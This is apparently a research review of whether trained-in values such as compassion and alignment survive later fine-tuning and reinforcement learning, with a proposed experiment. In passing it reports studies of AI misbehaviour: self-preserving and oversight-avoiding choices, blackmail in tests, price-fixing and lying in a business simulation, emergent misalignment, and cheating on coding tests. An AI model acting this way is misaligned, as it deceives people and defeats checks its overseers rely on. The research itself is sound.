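They repeated the toy experiment with clothes and digits, but their network had learned only about clothes before it trained on the odd-and-even task. Reinforcement learning then reduced its accuracy on clothes from 88.7% to 16.7%. The network in *RL's Razor* had practised both tasks beforehand, which may explain why it forgot more slowly. Reinforcement learning seems to cause little forgetting mainly when the model can already produce good answers. Luo, Wang and colleagues also argue that earlier studies found little forgetting partly because they used old datasets that the models had probably seen in pretraining.

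Kumar, Zhang and colleagues tested four text-only models, and reinforcement learning caused far less forgetting in them than in the models that read images. The collapse in counting still shows the risk of relying on averages, but it is weaker evidence that an ordinary coding run would do similar damage to a language model.

### Forgetting within one long run

A model can also forget parts of the task it is training on. In *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026) ran prolonged reinforcement learning without a KL penalty on fixed sets of problems. For each problem, they recorded the model's current success rate and its best so far. If a model goes from solving a problem 20% of the time to 80%, then drops to 50%, it has gained 60 percentage points and lost 30 of them.

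*Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain* (2026) describes models that lose the ability to solve earlier problems while they learn new ones from the same training set. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model training on mathematics gained an average of 28.2 points but lost 17.5 of them by the end. Replaying the model's own earlier successes reduced the loss to 4.5 points and raised its final accuracy from 34.4% to 41.3%.

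One possible cause of forgetting is that a problem the model always solves no longer affects the weights, so training doesn't exercise the ability to solve it until the model starts to fail again. To test this explanation, Shen and colleagues also ran supervised training on successful answers in the order reinforcement learning had produced them. The model forgot much less when they shuffled the same answers. It still forgot when they included the problems it always solved, so the lack of signal from those problems can't be the whole explanation.

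Some losses become hard to reverse. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts is about 15%. If it solves the problem 0.1% of the time, that chance is under 2%, so training rarely has anything to reinforce. On one set of number puzzles, ordinary training stalled within 150 steps and ended at 31.8% accuracy, while training with replay reached 58.6%.

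In these experiments, a KL penalty preserved most of the original abilities in coding but worked less well than replay in mathematics. Shen and colleagues point out that a penalty towards the original model can't protect abilities learned later. This limitation matters less for dispositions that come from pretraining.

Long runs may also damage abilities outside the training task. *Beyond Reasoning Gains* (2025) reports that open reasoning models got worse at perception and at staying faithful to their input, and warns that prolonged training without regularization can cause such losses. However, most of the detailed evidence on long runs concerns problems that compete directly with one another. Sorting problems have less in common with grief, so training on them should interfere less with a disposition towards grieving people.

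### Lost abilities and hidden ones

*Spurious forgetting* is a drop in performance that reflects disrupted access to knowledge the model still has. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* traces much of this disruption to the first steps of training on a new task. Freezing the model's lowest layers reduced the disruption.

*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* describes a small transformer that learned facts about invented people and then trained only on facts about new people. Its recall of some old facts collapsed, but the hidden knowledge partly returned as the same training continued. Recall then slowly declined. The collapse came from a shift that moved all the old representations in the same direction and left their relations to one another mostly intact. Once the model had learned the new facts, training reversed much of the shift. The later decline came from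 separate, accumulating changes to the representations of individual facts.

In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) found a similar split that is more directly relevant to passive decay. They trained transformers on an artificial language in which every symbol has several equivalent forms, then continued training on text that used only half of those forms. The models soon stopped writing the missing forms, but when one appeared in the input, they still correctly predicted the text after it. This ability deteriorated only after orders of magnitude more training.

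The models first stopped writing the missing forms, because supervised training actively lowers the probability of anything that its examples leave out. They later stopped understanding those forms, a passive loss whose timing matches random drift. The time until a model stopped writing the forms was proportional to 1/η, where η is the learning rate, and the time until it stopped understanding them was proportional to 1/η². Weight decay sped up the loss of understanding, and a pull towards the pretrained weights delayed or prevented it. A transformer that had learned two languages and was then trained on only one showed the same two stages.

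If these proportions hold for large models, lowering the learning rate from the experiment's 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁶ would make the passive loss take 10,000 times as long. The experiment is the most direct evidence so far that drift can erode unused representations in a language model, but it also gives reason to expect very little such erosion in current reinforcement learning.

Abro and Tahir (2026), in *Spectral Unforgetting*, tried to repair damaged models without further training. They subtracted the original weights from the fine-tuned ones and split the difference in each weight matrix into parts, using the decomposition described earlier for principal directions. They kept the strong parts and discarded the weak ones. For a square matrix, the strong parts are those at least 2.86 times as strong as the median.

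They applied this repair to two models with 3 and 4 billion parameters, each fine-tuned on seven tasks. On average, it reversed 81% of the damage on other benchmarks and kept 97% of the accuracy on the new task. In the most extreme case, fine-tuning on medical questions had reduced a model's score in school mathematics from 93.0% to 1.1%, and the repair brought it back to about 82%.

The repair shows that most of the damage came from changes that the new task hardly needed. This fits Abro and Tahir's explanation that noise accumulates in the weights because nothing in training removes it, although the weak parts could also contain small systematic changes. The repair doesn't show that the fine-tuned model still had the ability in a hidden form, because it puts back most of the original weights. Averaging the original and fine-tuned weights reversed almost as much damage, 76%, but lost more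 of the improvements on other benchmarks. Abro and Tahir tested only supervised fine-tuning, which changes the weights much more than reinforcement learning does.

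## Experiments on whether trained-in values survive later training

Most forgetting experiments measure abilities such as counting or school mathematics. A few studies instead train a value into a language model, then train the model on something else and check whether the value is still there. None of them tests whether concern for people survives a long training run on coding, but some come close.

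### Compassion for animals after two kinds of fine-tuning

In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model that had been mid-trained on 3,000 synthetic documents about compassion for animals. They fine-tuned one copy on 5,000 programming examples and another, with the same settings, on 5,000 examples of general help, such as answering questions, summarizing and brainstorming. They trained two more copies by reinforcement learning, one on programming prompts and one on general prompts.

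Their test, ANIMA, consists of requests for advice in situations that affect animals. In one, a farmer asks how to manage several hundred wild horses that are trampling young trees. Another language model judges the answer on points such as whether it acknowledges that animals can suffer and whether it offers less harmful options.

| Training after the compassion documents | English questions | Other languages |
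|---|---|---|
| None | 60.2% | 38.6% |
| Fine-tuning on programming | 65.2% | 48.6% |
| Fine-tuning on general help | 35.7% | 22.9% |
| Reinforcement learning on programming | 30.3% | – |
| Reinforcement learning on general help | 15.4% | – |

Fine-tuning on programming did not measurably lower the score. With only 30 English questions, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 5 points to a gain of 15, so a small loss remains possible. Fine-tuning on general help lowered the score by about 25 points. The same pattern appeared in other languages, although all the fine-tuning data were in English.

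The programming result could still hide some loss of compassion, because fine-tuning also teaches a model to answer questions properly. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026) reports that general fine-tuning raised a model's ANIMA score from 10% to between 17% and 20%, even though the model had no compassion training. If programming examples have a similar effect, a gain of 7 to 10 points could have masked a loss of about the same size. Testing this would require fine-tuning a model that never saw the compassion documents on the same programming examples.

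The drop after training on general help probably overstates the loss of compassion. ANIMA includes control questions that test whether a model limits its concern to beings that could plausibly be sentient. The model's score on these fell from 56% to 22%, and two of 20 sampled answers contained garbled text, so the fine-tuning had damaged the model more broadly. Its answer about the horses was only four sentences long and covered culling, fencing, permits and costs. The model trained on programming gave a longer list that included fertility control, relocation and the ethical drawbacks of culling. Because the judge gives credit for each consideration, it will give a lower score to a model that has only learned to be brief.

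Seawell and colleagues also tested broader moral reasoning, with less stable results. On 67 English scenarios, the programming model outscored the general-help model by 25.5 points in one run and only 2.8 in another. The gap in compassion persisted when they repeated the test.

### Why related training did more harm

If compassion had faded only from disuse, the two fine-tuning runs should have weakened it about equally, because they used the same learning rate and weight decay and up to 250 updates each. The content of the examples must therefore explain most of the difference.

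The pattern fits the earlier prediction that forgetting is worst when a new task attaches different outputs to familiar features. Requests for advice about gardening and about wild horses share many features, while a request for a sorting function shares few with either.

The general-help examples could do this damage without arguing against compassion, because thousands of practical answers without moral remarks are enough to teach a model to leave such remarks out. This is a mild form of active overwriting. Seawell and colleagues also suggest that the training displaced the model's internal representations of the value, but they didn't examine those representations, so the model may still represent animal suffering and no longer mention it.

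The study was too short to provide much evidence about slow passive decay. At a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ and a weight decay coefficient of λ = 0.01, 250 updates shrink an unused weight by about 0.01%. The researchers also trained only low-rank adapters, so weight decay couldn't shrink the original weights.

Brazilek and Tidmarsh found a larger loss after general fine-tuning in a related experiment. A Llama assistant trained on compassion documents scored 76.8% on an earlier version of ANIMA, but 47.9% after training on 2,500 general instruction examples. Another copy, which had learned compassion from example conversations instead of documents, went from 40.4% to 41.7%. After 5,000 general examples, both copies scored about 52%.

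Much of what remained may not have been the trained-in value. In a separate comparison in the same paper, a model trained on documents about urban density scored 44.8%, so an assistant can apparently get close to half marks on this test without special training in compassion.

### The larger loss under reinforcement learning

After reinforcement learning on programming, the compassion score was 30.3%, about half the original 60.2%. (One table labels the reinforcement learning scores as multilingual, but according to the text and appendix, they come from the same 30 English questions.) This is the most worrying result in the study, since the prompts had nothing to do with animals. The drop would be strong evidence of passive decay if the reward had been neutral.

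The reward was probably not neutral. Seawell and colleagues scored the answers with Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model trained on human preferences, instead of running the programs against tests. Such a model may give higher scores for a certain length, tone or degree of confidence as well as for correct code. It scored no answers about animals during this training, so it couldn't penalize compassion directly. But it could reward a brisk, task-focused manner that then carried over to questions about animals.

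A reward model can also introduce its own values. *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) cites work that traces value biases in reward models to the pretrained models they were built from. A developer who wants a neutral reward for code should therefore use automatic tests.

Weight decay can't explain the drop. The run used 1,500 prompts at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, so even with one update per prompt and a weight decay coefficient of 0.1, an unused weight would shrink by less than 0.1%. Random drift is harder to rule out, because Seawell and colleagues report only one run of each kind.

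The models may also have become worse at answering moral questions in general. On the multilingual test of moral reasoning, the two models trained by reinforcement learning scored 26% and 28%, compared with 51% and 52% for the fine-tuned ones. Training on programming and training on general help gave almost the same result, which suggests that the lower scores were a side effect of the method or its settings.

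Earlier results from the same research group suggest the opposite. Brazilek and Tidmarsh found that conventional fine-tuning greatly reduced compassion but reinforcement learning did not. They used an OpenAssistant reward model, as did Seawell and colleagues in their general-help run, which ended at 15.4%. The prompts and other details differed, but neither paper explains why similar methods had such different effects. Until someone repeats these runs with several random seeds, the 30.3% result is weak evidence about reinforcement learning on code in general.

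### Values from text about AI systems

*Alignment Pretraining* tested a much larger intervention, training a 6.9-billion-parameter model with about 5.5 billion extra tokens of synthetic text in which AI systems behave well. In thousands of test scenarios, the model then chose between two actions, one of which would help the AI preserve itself, gain resources or avoid oversight. It chose this misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 45% for a model trained without the extra text.

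Both models then went through the same post-training, which used about 4 billion tokens of supervised fine-tuning data and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. When the prompt asked for a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, the rates were 9% and 34%. The difference shrank from 36 percentage points to 25, mostly because post-training improved the ordinary model.

Across several settings, post-training made the models with the extra text slightly worse. The researchers suggest this happened because the safety examples in post-training dealt with toxic content and dangerous requests, while the scenarios dealt with deception and power-seeking. If they are right, the models got little direct practice at avoiding deception during post-training, yet their tendency to avoid it weakened only slightly. But this post-training didn't include outcome-based reinforcement learning.

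OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, filled that gap. The researchers started with a model about the size of o4-mini, an earlier OpenAI reasoning model. They trained one copy on 340 million tokens of the stories about well-behaved AI systems and a second on stories about badly behaved ones, while a third skipped this stage. All three then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions, with checkable rewards and no safety training. Apart from the supervised stage, this is close to a neutral reward.

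After this training, the three copies still differed in the expected order on multiple-choice scenarios like those in the stories, though by less than in *Alignment Pretraining*. The score of the copy trained on favourable stories stayed level or fell slightly during reinforcement learning. On more realistic conversations, that copy and the one trained on unfavourable stories scored about the same in most tests. The three copies' average scores did not differ significantly on tasks where they acted as agents.

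The stories may never have changed behaviour in realistic settings, so this result does not prove that reinforcement learning erased the value. On most of the conversation tests, alignment improved during reinforcement learning, although the reward did not target it. The near-constant multiple-choice scores are better evidence about passive decay, and they suggest that it was slow or absent.

In Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report more lasting effects. They trained models on documents about the company's constitution for its Claude models and on stories about admirable AI systems. In one test, this training reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment, the benefit of constitution documents persisted through reinforcement learning, but that reinforcement learning targeted harmlessness, so it exercised the value instead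 of leaving it unused.

Murthy and colleagues provide indirect evidence from a study of politeness. They asked models what a speaker would say about, for example, a friend's cake that deserves one star out of five. They used the answers to estimate how much weight a model gives to being informative, being kind and appearing to care about both. They then followed two models, Qwen and Llama, through training on two preference datasets with two algorithms.

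The two models still differed at the end of training, and the choice of starting model seemed to matter more than the preference data or the algorithm. The largest changes came in the first quarter of training, which looks more like quick adaptation to a new signal than slow fading. But the developers had already post-trained both starting models, so the lasting differences may not come from pretraining. The preference data also rewarded qualities such as honesty and harmlessness, so the reward wasn't neutral.

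### When a simpler motive earns the same reward

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) tests the situation in *AI 2027*, where a simpler motive earns the same reward as the original one, in an artificial setting. The models assign crews to trading ships in an invented world. The researchers first trained some copies on documents about dispatchers who follow a fair-allocation charter, and others on unrelated text. They then trained all the copies on cases where the charter's choice was also the cheapest crew, and tested them on cases where it was not.

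The charter motive mostly survived training on supervised examples, with a 110-billion-parameter model choosing the charter's crew 90% of the time. But when 2% of the examples (164 of 8,192) favoured the cheaper crew, contrary to the charter, that rate fell to 13%. In conversation, the model's answers still showed knowledge of the charter and endorsed it about as often as before.

Reinforcement learning weakened the charter motive even without conflicting examples. In a smaller model that answered without written reasoning, charter documents raised the rate of charter-following 34 points above the control after supervised training, but only 8 points after reinforcement learning. A version that reasoned before answering lost only a little of its initial advantage over 256 steps. It sometimes quoted the charter word for word but still chose the cheapest crew.

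The models could still recall the charter but no longer acted on it, which resembles the loss of a readout. The results also resemble those from the small networks in which one strategy displaced another that gave the same answers. Comparing prices is simpler than applying a charter with several clauses and tie-breaks, so reinforcement learning can probably strengthen the price rule more easily. Concern for people is again at risk only in tasks where that concern helps determine the answer.

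Another kind of loss appeared in an experiment with "Python 4", an invented programming language in which every line ends with a double semicolon. Mid-training documents described eight unusual rules, but the fine-tuning examples used only four. As the models practised those four, they followed the other four less and less, at every model size tested. This loss again came from supervised examples that left something out, and training with a pass-or-fail reward need not have the same effect.

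Later training that directly conflicts with a value does even more damage. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) models an agent that counts how often its environment has rewarded following a rule and how often it has rewarded finishing the task regardless of the rule. The agent follows the rule at a rate equal to the first count's share of the total. If the counts are 90 and 10, it takes 80 further rewards for the task alone to lower rule-following from 90% to 50%. With counts of 900 and 100, it takes 800. In small neural networks, which keep no such counts, training on the task alone quickly erased the learned behavior unless the researchers replayed earlier experience. Both a value's initial strength and whether training continues to exercise it therefore affect how well it survives.

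### Safety behaviour after harmless fine-tuning

Qi, Zeng and colleagues reported a similar problem with safety training in 2023, when they found that ten harmful examples could undo it. Ordinary instruction data, including the Alpaca and Dolly collections, also weakened it, as Seawell and colleagues recount. Dolly also supplied the general-help examples in the compassion study. Seawell and colleagues cite a later comparison in which fine-tuning on code weakened safety less than fine-tuning on general chat or help.

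More recent results are mixed. *When Safety Routing Breaks* found that harmless fine-tuning disrupted refusals. *Alignment Pretraining* fine-tuned its finished models on another 728 million tokens of quiz questions and Python programs, and the rates of misaligned choices hardly changed. This run used 1.86 million conversations, about 370 times as many as each run in the compassion study. The result is the best evidence so far that a value can survive a large amount of unrelated supervised training.

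Part of this stability may come from how the experiment was set up. The models had already seen the quiz questions in mid-training, so that part of the data taught them little. The quiz and the alignment test both use multiple choice, so the training gave the models practice with the test format. A model could keep choosing the right option while its behaviour in open conversation changed.

The favourable pretraining gave no such protection against harmful data. All of the same models became broadly misaligned when the researchers fine-tuned them on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports tips, whatever text about AI they had seen in pretraining. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues did find some resistance in a model trained by reinforcement learning on beneficial traits, but they note that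 large amounts of any reinforcement learning might have the same effect.

Refusals may be more fragile than other dispositions because models learn them late and from relatively few examples. Compassion learned from 3,000 documents may be fragile for the same reasons. Models learn concern for people from a vast amount of human text, so later training may remove it less easily than these experiments suggest.

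### An experiment that could settle the question

None of these studies combines a value of known strength, a neutral reward and long training. An open model with about 8 billion parameters would be large enough for a useful test that combines all three.

The researchers would first install a value by mid-training, using several amounts of text to see whether a stronger value lasts longer. An invented value, like the shipping charter, is useful because pretraining neither supplies nor opposes it. The researchers should also test concern for people, which the model already has. Control copies would train on the same amount of unrelated text and then go through the same later stages. These copies would show how much of any change in the scores comes from better or worse answering in general. They would also show how quickly a model learns the value from nothing, which the researchers could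 compare with how quickly a faded value returns.

The main training would be at least 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on programming, with automatic tests as the only source of reward. It should update all the weights and keep a 32-bit copy of them, so that rounding doesn't erase small changes. Half of the runs would use problems that never mention people and half would use story problems, to separate inactive features from active but unrewarded ones.

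The researchers would need to check that the reward is neutral, not assume it. For each problem, they could compare how often attempts pass with and without an expression of the value. To reliably detect a difference of one percentage point when half of all attempts pass, they would need about 39,000 attempts of each kind. That is as many as the Nemotron coding run produced in 38 steps. They should repeat the check during training, because the result may change as the model learns.

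Additional runs would isolate the possible causes of a loss:

| Run | What could weaken the value |
|---|---|
| Test-based reward, λ = 0 | Interference from learning to program, competition for room, noise |
| Test-based reward, λ = 0.1 | The same, plus ordinary weight decay |
| Equal reward for every attempt, λ = 10 | Weight decay alone |
| Coin-flip reward without clipping, λ = 0 | Noise alone |
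| Test-based reward with a small penalty for expressing the value, λ = 0 | The same as in the top row, plus active overwriting |

In the third run, equal rewards give no gradient, so only weight decay changes the weights. The decay coefficient λ has to be unusually high because an ordinary one would barely shrink the weights in 10,000 steps. With λ = 10 and a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, the weights shrink by about 10%, enough to show how sensitive the trained-in value is to this shrinkage.

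The test of the value would need more questions than the 30 in the compassion study, which left an uncertainty of about 10 points in either direction. Reducing that to 2 points would take roughly 730 questions. Several judges, including people, should score the answers, and the analysis should correct for their length. The researchers should also measure whether the model still represents the relevant features internally.

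Each run would need to be repeated with several random seeds. If the value rises with some seeds and falls with others, random drift is the likely cause. If it falls with every seed, training is consistently pushing against it. Another run with half the learning rate and twice as many steps would help confirm this, because it would reduce random drift but not the effect of a steady push.

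## Circuits shared between understanding people and doing tasks

All four routes to fading assume that the current training has no use for the disposition. That may be wrong for concern for people, because a model could need much of the same circuitry to do its tasks. The argument for this kind of protection makes four claims:

1. Many tasks require the model to understand people, such as the user who makes a request, the author of a document or whoever grades the result.
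2. The model understands people by means of features that it learned from human text.
3. Weakening those features would lower the reward, so training maintains them.
4. Concern for people depends on the same features, so it survives along with them.

If all four claims are true, training maintains the circuits behind concern without rewarding concern itself, but none of the claims implies the next.

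### How much understanding of people a task needs

A competitive programming problem states exactly what the program must do. A model might do slightly better by guessing which special cases the test writer had in mind, but most of the work is finding an algorithm. Making a report clearer for the user's boss requires more understanding of people, because the model has to infer what the boss already knows and what the user hopes to achieve. Tutoring, customer support and negotiation require the most, and a model doing them often needs to recognise that someone is upset, since upset people respond differently.

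If a person or another language model grades the answers, training also rewards predicting what the grader will like. This exercises the model's understanding of people, but the model can earn approval through flattery as easily as through concern for people.

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, provide some evidence on which training tasks involve emotions. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions. They computed a vector for each emotion by averaging the model's activations on that emotion's stories and subtracting the average across all emotions. They then searched transcripts of the model's reinforcement learning tasks for places where a sample of these vectors was most active.

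Most of these were passages where the task called for an emotional tone, such as role-play, or where the model was reading about someone's situation. Some came from ordinary computer work, where the "frustrated" vector became active when a program's interface didn't respond as expected, and the "panicked" vector when the data seemed contradictory. Emotion features are therefore active in some reinforcement learning tasks. But the researchers looked only at the strongest activations, so we can infer little about how active these features are in a typical coding problem.

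### Features that carry over from pretraining

There is stronger evidence that models understand people with features learned from human text. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) collect much of it in *The Persona Selection Model*. Some of it comes from sparse autoencoders, tools that split a network's activations into features. An autoencoder fitted to a model before post-training usually works well on the same model afterwards, so the features must have stayed largely the same.

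Features from pretraining also affect how the assistant behaves. Some features are active when people in the training text are sarcastic, secretive or sycophantic, and strengthening one of them makes the assistant behave that way too. In OpenAI's GPT-4o, a "toxic persona" feature is active on quotations from morally questionable characters. This feature also strongly influences whether harmful fine-tuning makes the model misbehave more generally.

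Marks and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect reuse. Pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of people pursuing many kinds of goals, so the model already has flexible machinery for acting as an agent. Post-training consists mostly of conversations in which the assistant behaves as a helpful and knowledgeable person could. Adapting the existing machinery is a simpler way to fit this data than building new machinery, and deep learning probably favours simpler solutions. They compare this with evolution, which adapted the same forelimb bones into arms, wings and flippers.

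This argument is plausible for conversation but weaker for tasks where understanding a human character in the text would not help. Marks and colleagues cite a study in which small pretrained models seemed to learn chess puzzles from scratch. They also warn that current tools may find reused features more easily than new ones, which would make reuse look more common than it is.

In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) fitted a crosscoder to a middle layer of the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, to measure how many features were new in the chat version. According to Marks and colleagues, under 1% of the features were specific to the chat version. Many of these concerned refusals, false statements by the user or questions about the model's own emotions, and 40% of them responded mainly to the markers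 between conversation turns. An earlier type of crosscoder had wrongly labelled many shared features as new.

A small number of features can still strongly affect behaviour. Minder and colleagues ran the chat model with the base model's activations in the middle layer, then added back selected features from the chat model. Of more than 70,000 features, the 1,588 most specific to the chat model closed half of the gap with the original chat model's predictions for the first few words of its answers. The next 1,588 closed only 6%.

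The under-1% figure also counts features that post-training added, but the protection argument depends on how many it removed. Minder and colleagues largely didn't explore the features found only in the base model. Their method also can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that now responds to different inputs.

### The Assistant Axis and persona vectors

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, studied the assistant's character as a whole. They asked three open models to play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and averaged the activations for each role. In all three models, the largest difference between roles ran from fantastical characters to evaluators, reviewers and consultants. The models' ordinary assistant behaviour was close to the consultants' end. The researchers call the direction from the average role to the ordinary assistant the *Assistant Axis*.

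When the researchers ran the same role-play text through the base version of Gemma 2 27B, the main directions of difference were nearly identical to those in the chat version. They also took the axis from two chat models, strengthened it in the corresponding base models, and had those models complete sentences such as "My job is to". The completions then described therapists and consultants more often, as well as people who were friendly, kind or helpful.

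This is some of the best evidence for the protection argument. The role a model plays when it does tasks appears to come from human roles that already include kindness, so training that reinforces the role might also reinforce the kindness. But training on code exercises only part of the role. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, the models stayed close to the assistant end while helping with code and drifted away from it when a user talked through emotional problems. Long training on code would therefore do the least to stabilise the model's character in emotional conversations, where concern is especially important.

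Researchers have also found directions for single traits. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes models' personalities as fluid and liable to change unexpectedly. Its method needs only a definition of a trait to find the trait's direction. Adding that direction to the activations brings out the trait. The main experiments covered evil, sycophancy and hallucination, with further tests on others such as politeness and apathy. Marks and colleagues point out that prompts and fine-tuning both change a model's character along these directions, and that the directions consist partly of features that are active on pretraining text.

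The evidence that characters reuse the same circuits is mixed. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* identifies a vector that tracks a model's choices between tasks across a range of prompts and situations, which suggests that different characters share some of the mechanisms behind preferences. But *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* reports that a model encodes the same trait, such as assertiveness, differently depending on the character it is playing. If so, practising a trait while playing a careful programmer might do little to maintain it when the model talks with someone who is grieving.

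### The speaker's emotions and the other person's

Concern requires a model to represent how the other person feels. To test whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 does this, Sofroniew and colleagues generated dialogues in which the two speakers had different emotions. They found one set of directions for the current speaker's emotions and another, nearly orthogonal set for the other speaker's. Dialogues between "Person 1" and "Person 2" gave much the same directions, so neither set was specific to the assistant.

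This weakens the support from the coding transcripts. When the "panicked" vector activates in response to contradictory data, it represents the assistant's own reaction. Training that uses this vector won't necessarily preserve the nearly orthogonal vector that represents another person's panic.

The model also combines emotional features with an understanding of the situation. In one test, a user wrote happily that Tylenol had taken away their pain. When the dose in the message rose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, the "terrified" vector became more active, although the user sounded just as cheerful. In other messages, some sad and some excited or bored, the "loving" vector rose just before the assistant's reply. The model seems to move from understanding a person to preparing a caring response.

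To see what post-training had changed, Sofroniew and colleagues applied the same vectors to the base model. Just before the assistant's reply, the pattern of activity across emotions in the base model correlated with that in the finished model at 0.83 for neutral questions and 0.67 for emotionally difficult ones. So the two models were less alike in the emotionally difficult conversations, where concern matters more. The comparison assumes that each vector represents the same emotion in both models, so it can't show whether post-training changed the directions that represent those emotions.

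Post-training changed the vectors' activity in almost the same way for both kinds of question, with a correlation of 0.90. It made emotion vectors such as "brooding" more active and ones such as "enthusiastic" less active. Changes in emotional tone may therefore spread from one kind of conversation to another. Since Claude's post-training included many kinds of task, this doesn't show that training on code alone would have the same effect.

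### Theory of mind in a few weights

*Theory of mind* is the ability to work out what others believe or want. A standard test describes a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". Someone who has read the label but not looked inside should expect chocolate. In *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025) looked for the weights that language models use for such tests.

They used gradients to find the weights that most influenced the answers, then excluded those that mattered most for predicting ordinary text. They replaced the remaining weights, at most 0.005% of each matrix, with the average value of the others. The table gives average scores on eight kinds of theory-of-mind question, along with *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text.

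| Model | Score before | Score after | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 61.7% | 49.0% | 6.14 | 7.46 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 64.9% | 47.9% | 7.22 | 8.37 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 66.9% | 43.4% | 6.85 | 8.12 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, instruction-tuned | 38.3% | 38.1% | 7.46 | 8.20 |
| Jamba 1.5 Mini | 61.8% | 63.4% | 7.77 | 7.67 |

Changing random weights had no such effect. The researchers tried changing different numbers of weights, and the table shows the most damaging choice for each model.

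These weights helped the models track the positions of words in a text and were not specialised for understanding people. Changing them also made the models worse at repeating a passage and at general knowledge tests. Jamba, which encodes word positions differently, had no comparable set of weights.

This only partly supports the protection argument. Programming also depends on keeping track of a long text, so training on code should keep such weights working. But these weights support a general ability that the model needs for almost everything it does, including understanding people. Their survival gives no reason to think that features specific to people, or the responses built on them, would also survive.

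### Understanding distress without responding to it

Predicting that someone is upset is different from caring about it. *Distilling Empathy from Large Language Models* (2025) uses a similar distinction, in which compassionate empathy means understanding and sharing another person's feelings and also being moved to help. A skilled negotiator may recognise desperation and use it to get a better price. Marks and colleagues mention a simulation in which Claude Opus 4.6 had to run a business for maximum profit. The model fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations, which takes some understanding of what other people believe and want.

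Cadile (2025), in *Detecting and Steering LLMs' Empathy in Action*, tested something close to the step from recognising a need to helping. Cadile defines empathy in action as a willingness to abandon a task to meet someone's need. In three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, Cadile compared activations on texts that put human wellbeing first with those on texts that put the task first. The resulting direction separated new texts of the two kinds almost perfectly. Using the direction to change the models' behaviour was harder, and succeeded about 65% of the time in a Qwen model and 62% in Phi-3.

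One scenario involved collecting coins while someone nearby was being harassed. When Cadile pushed the Qwen model away from empathy, it wrote, "While I note the harassment situation, my priority remains task completion". When Cadile pushed it towards empathy, it also mentioned the harassment, but stopped to help.

The samples were small, with 15 pairs of texts for testing the direction. The direction may also represent something other than concern. Cadile suggests it measures the absence of task focus, because even the empathic texts had negative scores. If so, training that makes a model focus more on its task could make it less likely to stop and help, without changing how well it recognises distress.

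### One feature with two readouts

A small calculation shows what a reward can and cannot maintain. Suppose a two-dimensional layer encodes "this person is upset" as (0.8, 0.6). One readout, (1, 0), helps the model predict how the person will reply. A second, (0.6, 0.8), leads it to offer help. Their dot products with the feature give signals of 0.80 for prediction and 0.96 for helping.

Now suppose the reward depends only on predicting the reply, and predictions are best when the first signal is 0.80. The table shows what happens if noise, weight decay or other training damages one part of this circuit.

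| Damage | Prediction signal | Helping signal | Does the reward push against it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.96 | – |
| The feature's first number halves | 0.40 | 0.72 | Yes |
| The feature's second number halves | 0.80 | 0.72 | No |
| The helping readout halves | 0.80 | 0.48 | No |

The reward therefore protects only the part of the feature that the prediction readout uses. It does not protect the rest of the feature or the helping readout, even though the feature is active and useful throughout.

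Even when the reward counteracts the weakening, the repair can be incomplete. After the first number halves, training can restore the prediction signal by changing the feature, the prediction readout or both. If gradient descent adjusts both at the same rate, the prediction signal returns to 0.80 but the helping signal reaches only 0.88. The stronger prediction readout makes up for the rest of the drop, so nothing restores the feature fully.

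The small transformers that lost in-context learning show the same limit. The older strategy disappeared even though the layer it shared with the newer one stayed in use.

Protection would be much stronger if the two readouts pointed the same way, or if helping used the output of the prediction circuit. The persona selection model suggests something like this. If an assistant's reply is a prediction of what a character would say, then a caring reply comes from the same machinery as any other prediction about people, and training on tasks would keep that machinery working. But the model would also have to keep predicting what a caring character would say, and a task that a caring and an indifferent programmer solve equally well doesn't determine which of the two it imitates.

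### How sharing can do damage

Gradients from a task can change the features that help with it, but they have little effect on inactive features. This may be why training models to give general help weakened their compassion for animals more than fine-tuning them on programming did.

In a more striking example, described by Marks and colleagues, models trained to give insecure answers to simple programming requests began to express a desire to harm people, although the training contained no such statements. They attribute this to the training shifting the model towards the character of a careless or malicious programmer, who is also more likely to mean harm in other ways. When the same examples came with an explicit request for insecure code, the models did not become broadly misaligned. Code and attitudes to people must therefore share something inside these models, which in this case allowed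 training on code to worsen the models' attitudes to people.

Sofroniew and colleagues also tested a model on coding tasks whose tests could not be passed without cheating. They strengthened or weakened the "desperate" vector by up to 10% of the usual size of the activations. The model cheated in about 5% of attempts at the weakest setting and about 70% at the strongest. If a training environment accepted such cheating, the reward would favour whatever made it more likely, including this vector. Reward could therefore maintain harmful tendencies as well as kind ones.

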